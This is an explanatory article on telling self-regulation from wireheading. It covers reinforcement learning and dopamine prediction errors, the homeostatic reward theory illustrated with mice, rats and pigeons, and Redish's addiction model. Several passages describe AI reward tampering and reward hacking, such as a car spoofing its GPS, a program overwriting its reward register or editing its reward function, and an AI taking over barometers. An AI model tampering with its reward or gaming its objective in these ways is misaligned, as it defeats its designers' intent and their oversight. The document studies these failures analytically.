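# Self-regulation and reward tampering: how to tell them apart in agents that act on their own reward

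## What a reward signal is and where an agent can act on it

Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with whatever produces it, instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The term goes back to experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. The usual machine example is a program that overwrites its own score. But animals and people constantly act on their own reward systems, and most of this is healthy. Eating and drinking, for example, change how rewarding the next mouthful will be. Explaining how a rat stimulating its brain differs from a rat drinking water requires some terms, most of which come from reinforcement learning theory.

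### Reward, value, policy and prediction error

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a piece of software. At each step it is in some situation, called its state. It acts, then receives a number, called the reward signal, and enters a new state. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines a policy as the agent's rule for choosing actions based on its state, and the value of a state as the total reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onward.

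An action can have a low immediate reward but a high value, because value includes the rewards expected later. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It receives +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Going to the charger earns 0, but it can be the best move when the battery is low, because a charged robot can go on collecting cans. The robot should therefore choose by value rather than immediate reward. This is harder because the robot receives rewards directly but has to estimate values from experience.

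It does so with prediction errors. A prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If the robot expects two cans from a corridor and finds three, the error is +1, and the robot raises its estimate for that corridor by some fraction of the error, say to 2.1. When rewards come late, the agent needs a version that also counts what the new state promises:

prediction error = reward + γ × (value of the new state) − (value of the old state)

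Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less than sooner ones. A positive error makes the agent more likely to repeat what it just did, and a negative error makes it less likely.

Brains appear to compute something similar. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) describes how neurons that release dopamine respond to rewards. A reward better than predicted excites them, a fully predicted one draws no response, and one worse than predicted depresses their firing. If the reward comes late, their firing dips when it was due and rises when it arrives. Most of the animal examples below therefore use dopamine as a stand-in for the learning signal, although the brain probably has no single number like the one the equations assume.

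### A thirsty mouse, step by step

A mouse has gone all night without water, and there is now a bottle in its cage. That is the state of the world.

The mouse has to sense both the water and its own need for it. The tongue detects the water at once. The need shows up in the blood as a rise in osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles, as the body dries out. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* locates the first sensors of osmolality in two small brain structures, the subfornical organ and a neighbour, which lack the barrier that separates most of the brain from the blood. Osmolality also affects motivation. *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation*, a study of monkeys, concludes that it is one of the main quantities the animal uses to work out how much water is worth to it.

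The sensors track the internal state, here the mouse's hydration, which the body holds near a setpoint. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the homeostatic theory of reward, in which the drive is the distance between state and setpoint, and the reward is the amount by which an outcome shrinks the drive. Suppose that, on an invented hydration scale, the setpoint is 100 and the mouse is at 90, so the drive is 10. A drink worth 4 points takes the mouse to 94 and the drive to 6, so the reward is 4. The same drink takes a mouse already at 100 to 104, which raises the drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* reports that water set off a prominent surge of dopamine in thirsty mice and a much weaker one in sated mice. These recordings fit the theory, at least in the size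 of the response.

The last steps are the prediction error and the change in behaviour. If the mouse expected a reward of 1 from this bottle and got 4, the error is +3, and it will go to the bottle sooner next time. Once it expects 4, the error is zero and the habit stays the same. The reward channel is the whole chain that produces the signal, from the sensed input through the internal state, the setpoint and the calculation to the learning signal. The target variable is what the signal is meant to regulate, here the body's water balance.

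*Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (Grove, Gray and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings of dopamine neurons in the midbrains of mice that drank for five minutes after a night without water. About 22% of the neurons fired in time with the licking. A larger group (39%) became active about ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was already gone. Water takes roughly that long to reach the blood. The researchers then offered salty water, which dehydrates mice but which inexperienced mice will drink in similar amounts. The response to licking still appeared, but the later response did not. When the researchers put plain water directly into the stomach, the later response returned.

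Drinking produces a quick signal tied to the tongue and a slow one tied to the blood. The quick signal can be wrong, but mice can correct it. When Grove and colleagues separated a fluid's effect in the mouth from its effect on the body, the mice soon learned to prefer whichever fluid rehydrated them. They failed to learn this if the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons in the period after drinking.

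### Six places to act

An agent that wants more reward, or that merely stumbles on a way to get it, can act at any point along this chain. Going from the outside in:

- The world. A thirsty person fills a glass at the tap.
- The sensed input. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of virtual reality, which people develop partly to fool their own reward systems about how interesting their surroundings are. Their machine counterpart is an imaginary self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.
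- The internal state. A person with diabetes injects insulin, and blood sugar falls without any change in what is on the plate.
- The setpoint. Someone who cuts down on salt for a couple of months often comes to find the old amount too salty. The level that counts as right has moved. Physiologists use the word allostasis for regulation that shifts the setpoint in response to demands, met or foreseen.
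- The reward calculation. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short online reference post, offers meditation as the human case: the circumstances stay as they were, and the person's response to them changes. A program would do the equivalent by editing the code of its reward function.
- The learning signal. A cigarette will do, since nicotine raises dopamine whether or not anything good has happened. The same post lists drugs that imitate dopamine at its receptors and, for a machine, writing a high number straight into the memory register that holds the reward.

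These categories overlap more than a list suggests. Meditation could just as well go under the setpoint, and "internal state" covers both the condition of the body and the brain's reading of that condition, which normally agree. Grove and colleagues separated the two by artificially activating thirst neurons in the subfornical organ of mice that had already drunk their fill, which made the mice drink voraciously. The false thirst had only a subtle effect on dopamine by itself, but it increased the dopamine response to water given afterwards, just as real dehydration does. A false reading early in the chain thus made a later reward bigger without anyone directly altering the learning signal.

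### Why influence over one's own reward is not enough

Defining wireheading as an agent influencing its own reward input is too broad, because it includes ordinary successful behavior. A mouse whose reward depends on its hydration influences that reward by drinking. A chess program influences its reward input by winning games, and every competent reinforcement learner does something similar. The homeostatic case is more awkward only because hydration is a variable inside the agent's own body, where tampering is also supposed to happen.

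Textbook theory avoids the difficulty by convention. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This puts muscles and sense organs outside the agent, along with the reward computation, even though that computation presumably takes place inside the body. They write that the reward computation defines the agent's task and "thus must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily." This is a sensible way to set up a learning problem, but it assumes a limit on the agent's power that may not hold for a person who can inject a drug or a program with write access to its own files.

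Wireheading can't be quite the same as having too much control over one's reward, although the word "arbitrarily" suggests that repair. The mouse can raise its reward only by finding water, and only until it is full, whereas the program can write down any number. But a person with a tap and a full refrigerator also has nearly free control over thirst and hunger, and nobody thinks anything is wrong with that.

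Or perhaps what matters is the route, and wireheading means going around the senses. The mouse experiments contain counterexamples in both directions. Water delivered straight into the stomach skips the tongue and leaves the animal properly hydrated. Salty water goes in by the normal route, produces the normal response during licking, and leaves the animal drier than before. (The mouse that drinks it is making a mistake, which is different again from tampering.)

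The stomach infusion and the salty water differ in their effect on the mouse's water balance. The burst of dopamine at the first lick is useful because liquid on the tongue normally predicts hydration ten minutes later. To classify these cases, we have to specify the target variable that the signal stands for. We can then ask whether an intervention changed the signal and the target together or the signal alone.

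This creates a difficulty, because the wiring doesn't show what the target is. Stuart Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) accepts this and puts wireheading "in the eye of the beholder": if all anyone wants from a program is the highest score in a game, by whatever means, then a program that takes control of the scoreboard is doing its job. We can at least ask a machine's designers what they wanted, but for a mouse we have to argue from biology. People are the hardest case, since a person's health and a person's own aims are both plausible targets and they don't always agree. Whether a meditator is regulating or tampering depends a good deal on whether the distress was a false alarm or an accurate signal of a situation that needed fixing.

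### How authors use the words

Reward hacking is the broadest term and covers any way an agent collects reward that the designers did not intend. A comment under Armstrong's post divides it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward, and reward tampering, where the agent modifies that process. Below, reward gaming means that the agent acts on the world without interfering with the reward channel. Armstrong imagines an AI that earns reward for raising air pressure. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be gaming, while taking over the world's barometers and setting them to read high would be tampering. DeepMind (2020), which calls gaming "specification gaming", gives the example of a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers. A student who altered the mark in the teacher's book would be tampering.

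Reward hacking and wireheading need different remedies, because even a perfect reward function doesn't help if the agent can replace it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) points out that the remedy for most reward hacking today is a better-specified reward, while the remedy for wireheading is a design in which the agent cannot come to control its reward signal at all.

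Wireheading is the older name for reward tampering, and the sections that follow use the two terms as synonyms. Other work often distinguishes them. Some papers, including the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), use "wireheading" only for tampering at a single point in the reward channel, while others use it for tampering along most of the chain.

| Source | What "wireheading" covers |
|---|---|
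| *Causal Machine Learning* | Rewriting the source code of the reward function; tampering with human feedback or with inputs counts separately |
| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Altering the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm; changing the reward function counts separately |
| Africa and Ting | Manipulating the measurement process, as a subset of reward hacking |
| Armstrong | Manipulating a narrow measurement channel so that it stops measuring the goal |

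The term "reward hacking" is also used inconsistently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "gaming" in its title, but its abstract defines "reward hacking", as the case where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true one. The online post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a usage in which undesired behaviour counts as reward hacking only if it scores highly under the reward function that trained the model, so nobody can identify it from the behaviour alone.

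Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering in their introduction, but later describe tampering with the reward function's inputs as a variety of gaming. Despite this inconsistency, the most useful starting point is still their informal account of tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. Its counterpart, self-regulation, means acting on one's own reward channel in a way that serves the target variable, as with the insulin injection and the glass of water. The difficulty is deciding which influence is inappropriate, and that requires first knowing how an agent with needs computes its reward.

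## How a homeostatic agent computes its reward

The theory behind the thirsty mouse's reward comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. In their model, an animal can have several needs at once, and its drive can grow faster than the gap between its state and its setpoint. They prove that an animal pursuing this kind of reward also keeps its body stable, but only under a condition that an artificial sweetener can violate.

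### Needs, drive and reward

Keramati and Gutkin describe the body's condition as a point in a "homeostatic space", which has one axis for each variable the body regulates, such as glucose, temperature or osmolality. Call the point H, its coordinates h1, h2 and so on, and the setpoint H*. The drive D is a measure of the distance between H and H*:

D(H) = (|h1* − h1|^n + |h2* − h2|^n + …)^(1/m)

A meal changes the body by some amount K, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

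r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Keramati and Gutkin choose the exponents so that n > m > 1. Because n is larger than m, the drive rises faster as the gap widens, so a pellet gives a hungrier rat more reward. Hungrier rats do work harder for a pellet before they give up. Because m is larger than 1, having one need reduces the reward for meeting another. Take n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal that is 2 units short of food and eats 1 unit. If it has no other need, its drive falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. If it is also 3 units short of water, its drive falls only from 9.85 to 9.06, and the reward for the same food is about 0.8. Real needs interfere with each other in a similar way. For example, animals short of calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus.

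The 2014 paper mistakenly gives m = n = 1 as the case of ordinary straight-line distance. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), the two authors' first statement of the theory, gives the correct values, m = n = 2.

With a single need, only the ratio n/m matters, and n = 4 with m = 2 makes the drive the square of the gap between the setpoint and the animal's current level, h. Suppose the setpoint is 10 and the animal is at 4, so that D = (10 − h)² = 36, and every meal adds 3 units. The first meal raises h to 7 and lowers the drive to 9, for a reward of 27. The second raises h to 10 and lowers the drive to 0, for a reward of 9. The third raises h past the setpoint to 13, which brings the drive back up to 9, for a reward of −9. The animal should eat twice and stop, and it needs no separate satiety signal because the reward for a third meal is negative.

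Recent recordings from rats mostly fit the homeostatic account. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) infused salt solution into the mouths of rats, some of them sodium-depleted. Only the depleted rats responded with appetite, and their appetite faded during the session only if they received the stronger of two solutions, which makes up the deficit faster. Dopamine release followed a similar pattern, but it dropped sharply just before the behaviour changed, whereas a squared drive predicts a steady decline. Either the real drive function has some other shape, or the brain does something more like switching between states than subtracting one drive level from another.

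A simpler version of the model multiplies the need by the size of the meal. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) starts from a squared function like the one above and approximates it with this product. The approximation captures how a rat's dopamine response to salt depends on whether the rat is short of sodium. Scaled to match the example, though, it would give rewards of 36, 18 and 0 for the three meals, so the penalty for overshooting disappears. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing for this penalty by giving a slightly deprived animal larger and larger portions and seeing whether their value eventually falls.

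### Why chasing reward keeps the body stable

The proof follows an agent along a route from its starting state to the setpoint and adds up two things on the way, the discounted rewards it collects and the discounted drives it passes through. Write D0 for the starting drive and D1, D2 and so on for the drive after each step. The total reward is

(D0 − D1) + γ(D1 − D2) + γ²(D2 − D3) + …

Every drive after D0 turns up twice. D1 comes in with a weight of −1 at the end of one step and +γ at the start of the next, which leaves −(1 − γ)D1. D2 leaves −γ(1 − γ)D2, and so on until the setpoint, where the drive is zero. So

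total discounted reward = D0 − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The agent can't change D0, which is where it started, and 1 − γ is positive. Whatever policy makes the reward as large as possible therefore makes the summed deviation as small as possible, and the other way round. Here are three routes for the hungry animal in the example, with γ = 0.9:

| Route from 4 to 10 | Total discounted drive | Total discounted reward | Total reward without discounting |
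|---|---|---|---|
| Eat twice | 9 | 35.1 | 36 |
| Wait one step, then eat twice | 44.1 | 31.6 | 36 |
| Lose 3 units first, then eat three times | 120.7 | 23.9 | 36 |

The last column shows why the theorem fails without discounting. If γ is 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero, the deviation drops out of the equation, and every route pays the same. Such an agent has no reason to prefer dinner now to starving first and having dinner later. Keramati and Gutkin compare it to a walker who has an hour to get from a drop-off point to a pick-up point and wants to stay low, where each descent is a reward and each climb a punishment. With equal weights, the climbs and descents cancel by any path. (They write that the summed height cancels, which isn't right, since a walker who spends the hour on the hilltop has plainly been higher for longer. It is the sum of the ups and downs that ignores the path.)

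Yoshida and colleagues point to a link with reward shaping, which makes the failure easier to understand. In reward shaping, a programmer speeds up learning by giving an agent extra reward for progress towards a goal, in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Homeostatic reward consists of a shaping term of this kind and a small penalty, (1 − γ) times the drive, for each step the agent ends away from its setpoint. Only the penalty affects which policy is best. Without discounting (γ = 1), the penalty is zero and only the shaping term is left.

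The 2014 proof covers routes that end at the setpoint, in a body whose state changes only when the agent acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) object in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that such an agent could eat until full once and never act again. They give their agents bodies that run down without any action, and prove the result again in continuous time. The value of a policy is the current drive plus ln(γ) times the discounted deviation over the whole future. Since ln(γ) is negative, more reward still means less deviation, and the agent no longer has to end at a particular state. In a simulation, their agent also learned which parts of a small flat world held the resources it lacked.

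### The reward comes from an estimate

So far the reward has depended on what a meal does to the body, which the brain can't know until well after the first dopamine response. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain works from an estimate of the effect, based on taste, smell and the feel of food in the mouth. Call the estimate K̂. The reward becomes

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

while the body goes on moving by the true effect, from H to H + K.

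An experiment McFarland published in 1969 separates the two most clearly. Thirsty pigeons learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working and a new yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. Both groups stopped pecking the green key. The birds that could drink pecked the yellow key more and more, then slowed down as they filled up. The birds with the tube never took up pecking it, although it offered the same amount of water. In a further test, groups received different shares of their water by mouth and by tube, and when they stopped depended only on the total amount.

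Keramati and Gutkin reproduce both results by setting K̂ equal to K for water in the mouth and to zero for water in the tube. An agent that gets half its water by mouth and half by tube learns to expect half of what it receives. It pecks more slowly than an agent that drinks all its water, but it stops at the same total because the state of its body determines when it stops. They fitted the model's parameters to the first experiment and kept them for the second, so the second experiment is a fair test of the model.

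They set the zero by hand, however, and it can't be entirely right. Animals also learn from the slow signal from the blood, as Grove and colleagues showed in mice. In 2011, Keramati and Gutkin claimed only that food delivered straight into the stomach fails to motivate animals "in some cases". In one such case, rats did not learn to run down an alley for milk delivered through a tube, though they quickly learned to run for milk they could drink.

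### A sweetener that pays forever

The pigeons' brains undervalued the water in the tube. A sweetener has the opposite fault, and Keramati and Gutkin explain animals' liking for saccharin in this way: it tastes as if it will meet a need, and it has no calories. They add that their theorem holds only as long as K̂ is an unbiased estimate of K. (Even that is slightly generous. If the brain guesses 1 or 5 equally often for a meal worth 3, its guesses are right on average, but with a squared drive the average reward at h = 4 is 23, where an exact estimate would give 27.)

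Suppose the animal from the earlier example, at 4 with a setpoint of 10, takes a sip of a drink that tastes like 3 units of food but has no nutritional value. Its brain expects the drive to fall from 36 to 9 and issues a reward of 27. Because the body stays at 4, the drive stays at 36, and each later sip produces another reward of 27.

When the animal eats real food and rewards aren't discounted, its total reward along any route is its starting drive minus its final drive, because everything in between cancels. The three meals gave rewards of 27, 9 and −9, which add up to 27, or 36 − 9. A drive can't go below zero, so if the agent tracks its state accurately, its total reward can't exceed 36. Making itself hungrier to enjoy the next meal more doesn't raise the total, because the negative reward from getting hungrier exactly cancels the extra reward from the meal.

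Keramati and Gutkin use this cancellation to explain why an undiscounted agent ignores its route. The next step is an inference from their two equations that they don't draw. When the reward comes from an estimate, each reward is the true fall in drive plus an error, D(H + K) − D(H + K̂). The true falls still add up to at most 36, but if the estimate is biased, the errors don't cancel and nothing limits their sum. For the sweetener, the true fall is 0 and the error is 27, so a hundred sips give a total reward of 2,700.

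Discounting made the theorem hold in the earlier case, but it doesn't here. With γ = 0.9, an endless run of sips has a total discounted reward of 270, compared with 35.1 for two real meals. The biased agent also has a reason to stay hungry. A sip gives a reward of 9 at a level of 7, 27 at 4 and 45 at 1, so every real meal reduces the reward from later sips. If the agent could lower its own level from 4 to 1, its discounted total would rise from 270 to 360, even after a one-time penalty of 45. A fully fed animal would refuse the sweetener, because a sip at the setpoint gives a reward of −9. The agent in this example is mistaken, like the mice that drank salty water, and has not tampered with anything. But the arithmetic shows how much an agent could gain by corrupting its own estimates.

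The cap also requires that the agent lose reward for what its body loses between meals. Laurencon and colleagues' agent meets this condition because its reward tracks every change in the drive, including those caused by the body's slow decline. Other models leave this decline out of the reward, so their agents can keep gaining reward from meals for as long as their bodies keep running down, even if their estimates are perfect. This is harmless when the agent can't control this decline, but an agent that could reset its own needs would have a second way around the cap.

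### How experience corrects the estimate

Animals don't usually drink saccharin until they starve, probably because they learn its true effect. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) adds a rule that moves the estimated effect a fraction of the way towards the true effect after every drink. If that fraction is one half, the sweetener gives rewards of 27, then 15.75, then about 8.4. With this correction the total reward has a limit again, though it is 60 rather than 36.

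For their test case, Duriez and colleagues fitted simulated agents to the drinking behaviour of rats short of sodium. These rats drink lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride, because the two taste alike, and mostly ignore potassium chloride. Agents offered sodium and lithium together kept drinking both, and their estimate of the shared taste's value settled at about half of sodium's true value. They drank more than agents offered sodium and potassium and took longer to reach the setpoint. Agents offered only lithium drank it at first, but within 25 simulated minutes their estimate fell almost to zero and they had largely stopped. This last result is a prediction about rats that nobody had tested when the paper came out.

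Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, have since found something close to it for water. They used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks water but doesn't absorb it. Sham drinking quietened the brain's thirst neurons in proportion to the amount drunk, and the effect lasted tens of minutes after the animal stopped. The effect wore off with repetition. Experiments with concentrated salt water showed that the learning works in both directions. Quenched thirst is therefore a prediction about the body that the brain revises when it turns out false.

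This result also complicates the 2014 model, in which a wrong estimate affects the reward but the brain's reading of its need stays correct. In Liu and colleagues' animals, the reading changed too. Suppose the sweetener did the same, so that each sip raised the brain's reading from 4 to 7 to 10 while the body stayed at 4. Three sips would then give rewards of 27, 9 and −9, as food does, and the animal would stop after two. It could start again once the reading fell to match the body. A false reading of the need therefore limits the false reward, at least for a while, and a bias can continue to produce reward for years only where experience fails to correct it.

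### Acting before the need arises

Older drive theories had trouble explaining why animals eat before they are hungry or warm up before they are cold. Keramati and Gutkin model one such case, a rat experiment that Mansfield and Cunningham published in 1980. Each day the rats received a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. On the first day their temperature fell clearly below normal, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm up at the cue to offset the cooling that usually followed. After four days of the cue alone, this response had weakened, and when the researchers gave ethanol again, some of the cooling returned.

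In the simulation, an agent that meets the cue can either start a warming response or do nothing, and ethanol follows an hour later. Warming up immediately moves the agent away from its setpoint, which lowers its reward. But the model adds up the discounted changes in drive over the next 24 hours, and warming followed by ethanol produces less total deviation than ethanol alone. The simulated agents gradually learn to warm up, and when no ethanol follows, their temperature rises above the setpoint, as the rats' did.

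This matters for any attempt to recognise tampering by its effects. Someone who observed the rat only during the first hour would see it pushing its temperature away from normal for no visible reason, even though it was regulating well. Yoshida and colleagues give fever as a similar case, since a raised temperature can help the body clear an infection and so reduce the deviation over the long run. An observer has to follow the target variable for long enough and know what the animal had reason to expect. On the ninth day, the same warming response did not help the rat, but only because the cue no longer predicted what it had before.

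The setpoint stays fixed throughout this account, whereas theories of allostasis usually explain anticipation as a shift in the setpoint and treat the anticipatory response as a reflex. Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal should also be able to learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming.

### Does the theory explain the setpoint or assume it?

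In their 2014 *eLife* paper, Keramati and Gutkin define drive as an agent's distance from its setpoint and reward as a reduction in drive. Seeking reward therefore moves the agent toward its setpoint by definition. In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that the theory assumes what it claims to prove. Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding "Within this framework" to the claim in their abstract.

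That concession was right, and it applies more widely than they may have meant. The proof doesn't depend on what D measures. If D is the distance from some preferred level of nicotine in the blood, the same proof shows that an agent that maximises its reward will hold its nicotine level steady. The theorem can therefore show that an agent is regulating something, but not that the thing is worth regulating.

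So it matters a great deal where the setpoint comes from. Another reviewer called the setpoint and the homeostatic space a "convenient fiction" with no direct counterpart in biology. Keramati and Gutkin replied that the hypothalamus may encode a temperature setpoint near 37°C in the balance between neurons that respond to warmth and neurons that don't. They also argued that any system that comes to rest at a stable level can be described mathematically as if it had a setpoint there, so a critic who prefers to speak of "settling points" is talking about the same thing.

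The general answer works mathematically, but it leaves no correct level. If the setpoint is wherever the system settles, then a body that has settled around a daily dose of a drug has a new setpoint, and there is no basis for calling it wrong. Keramati and Gutkin give a better answer elsewhere in the paper. They treat the setpoint as tuned by evolution, so that the drive measures how unusual a state is for a surviving member of the species. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which gives agents access to each other's needs, likewise ties the setpoint to what keeps an agent viable. It also describes agents that get worse at looking after themselves as their condition declines. The sweetener drinker in the example could stay at 4 forever without harm, but an agent of this kind would deteriorate, and that would be a reason to call the sweetener bad for it, whatever its reward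 signal.

The same sceptical reviewer doubted the argument about discounting. An animal dies if its temperature reaches 45°C, so it could never take the extreme detours that discounting is supposed to discourage. The reviewer thought an uncertain future was a more plausible reason to discount. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation and added simulations of an agent that starts 30 units from its setpoint with no prior knowledge. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 such agents, each run for 1,500 steps, the greatest distance was 61 units. They conclude that animals can learn to avoid fatal states without visiting them. But nothing in the simulation can die, and 61 units is twice the starting distance. The agents also stay within bounds without discounting, so the result does not depend on the theorem.

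The reviewer also asked whether the theory could be falsified, given its free parameters. The revised paper lists five predictions, one of which is that an animal due to receive both something that relieves its need and something that worsens it should take the relief first. Keramati and Gutkin admit a more lasting limit, which is that the theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated variable. Companionship and novelty, for example, have no obvious setpoint. Later work has mostly extended the model within the kinds of reward it already covered. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to diet over long periods, and *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* applies it to changes of appetite in patients.

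The editors raised the obvious objection that people overeat and take drugs. Keramati and Gutkin responded with a model of overeating in which very palatable food adds a bonus T to the reward from the fall in drive. If T is 12 in the running example, the reward for the third meal rises from −9 to 3, and the animal eats past its setpoint. With a squared drive and meals of a fixed size K, they show that the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), here from 10 to 12. It also has the same effect as making the brain underestimate its internal state by 2 units.

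An inflated reward, a shifted setpoint and a misreading of the body's state are faults at different points in the reward channel, but in this model they produce identical choices, so watching what the animal eats can't distinguish them, at least while the portions stay the same. Changing the portions could single out the inflated reward, because with meals of 1 unit it would look like a setpoint shift of 6 units, while a setpoint that had really moved to 12 would stay there. Keramati and Gutkin left drugs, the other half of the editors' objection, to separate work.

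## Drugs that act on the learning signal

Cocaine, nicotine and heroin all raise dopamine, though by different routes. If dopamine carries the prediction error, such a drug produces the signal for "better than expected" no matter what the animal expected. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) models how this would affect an otherwise healthy learner. The model places the fault at the last link of the reward channel, and its predictions were specific enough for other laboratories to test. It failed two of those tests with cocaine, the drug Redish had in mind.

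### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Redish starts from ordinary temporal-difference learning, the method behind the prediction errors described earlier. After each step the learner makes two calculations:

prediction error = γ^d × (reward + value of the new state) − value of the old state

updated value of the old state = value of the old state + η × prediction error

Here d is the time spent waiting, and η, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error that the learner takes on board. Once the old state's value matches what follows it, the error is zero and learning stops. For a drug, Redish replaces the first equation with

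prediction error = max{γ^d × (reward + value of the new state) − value of the old state + D, D}

D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes chemically. The "max" takes the larger of the two quantities, so the error can never fall below D.

In his simulations, the drug brings an ordinary reward of 1.0 and a surge of only 0.025. A simplified example uses a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, and ends the episode with the reward, so the new state has a value of 0. The first natural reward of 1.0 gives an error of 1.0 and raises the value from 0 to 0.1. The next gives an error of 0.9 and raises the value to 0.19. The drug starts almost identically, with an error of 1.025 and a value of 0.1025. At the 36th dose, its value passes 1.0. From then on, the error is exactly 0.025, and every further dose adds 0.0025 to the value.

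| Times received | Value of natural reward | Next error | Value of drug | Next error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.16 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.41 | 0.025 |

At first, the agent takes the drug because it is rewarding, much as food is. The compulsion builds up later from the small surge, and Redish points out that this doesn't require any change in the brain's sensitivity to dopamine.

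The runaway depends entirely on the "max". Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, note that without it the drug's value would settle after a few learning steps. In the example it would stop at 1.025, making the drug a reward just 2.5% better than food. So the crucial assumption is that disappointment can never offset the surge. Redish mentions in another context that the dip in dopamine firing after a missed reward is much smaller than the burst after an unexpected one, which gives this assumption some support.

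Taken literally, though, the assumption strangely implies that the drug gains value even if a severe shock, worth −5, follows the very first dose. The ordinary part of the error is 1 − 5, or −4, but the "max" discards it, leaving an error of 0.025. If the shock comes before the drug, the agent learns to stay away, at least early in its drug use. Dezfouli and colleagues found this dependence on the order of events in their own model, which keeps Redish's "max", and they call the prediction questionable. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, which presents a later model, says the prediction contradicts the evidence, since animals become insensitive to the harm only after prolonged use.

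### Price, alternatives and a double response

Redish's agents choose each action with a probability proportional to its value, so they do not always take the drug, even as its value rises. If the alternative is worth 3, the agent in the table takes the drug 18% of the time after 10 doses and 53% of the time after 1,000. Redish suggests that this is why the vouchers clinics give patients for staying off drugs work for some people and not others. He expects vouchers to work best early in the move from casual use to addiction.

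Similarly, Redish's new claim about price was that drug users should respond to it less the more they have used the drug. In the model, a cost of 0.5 cancels half the value of the natural reward, however many times the agent has had it, but it cancels 43% of the drug's value after 100 doses and 15% after 1,000. In Redish's simulations, a rising cost reduced choices of the natural reward about twice as steeply as choices of the drug. Real drug users do respond to drug prices, but less than they do to the prices of other goods.

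The 2004 model's prediction holds for some users. In a review of the model's record, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) reports that most animals allowed to dose themselves with drugs are still deterred by what they must do or endure to get them. A small proportion become willing to do or endure almost anything, about the same as the proportion of human users who become addicted. Under the 2004 equations, every agent with a surge above zero should reach this state given enough doses, not just a minority.

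The model also predicts two bursts of dopamine where a natural reward produces one. If a tone reliably announces food, the burst moves from the food to the tone as the animal learns. With a drug, a burst should appear at the tone and another should remain at the drug, because the drug triggers dopamine chemically. Redish cited earlier recordings from rats trained with cocaine, in which both the signal and the cocaine raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain. Later measurements also showed both surges, but the response to the cue was in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the response to the drug was in its shell. This separation is hard to reconcile with a model that has a single error signal, because the drug's surge has to reach whichever circuit stores the value of the cue.

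### Blocking

The sharpest prediction concerns an effect called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin described in the 1960s. A rat first learns that a tone means food. The experimenter then switches on a light together with the tone and gives the same food. When the experimenter later tests the light alone, the rat typically responds to it very little, although the light came with food every time. A rat that never had the tone training readily learns that the light means food.

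Prediction errors explain this. By the time the light appears, the tone already predicts the whole reward of 1.0. When the rat receives 1.0, the error is zero, so it learns nothing about the light. With a drug, the error never reaches zero. Redish concluded that blocking should not occur with cocaine, and that the light should gain value even when it is paired with a fully trained tone.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested whether cocaine shows blocking, as food does. As Dezfouli and colleagues describe the experiment, one group of rats first gave themselves cocaine accompanied by a tone, and another group gave themselves cocaine with no signal. Both groups then received cocaine with the tone and a light together. When the researchers tested the light alone, it had become rewarding only for the rats without the tone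 training, so cocaine did show blocking.

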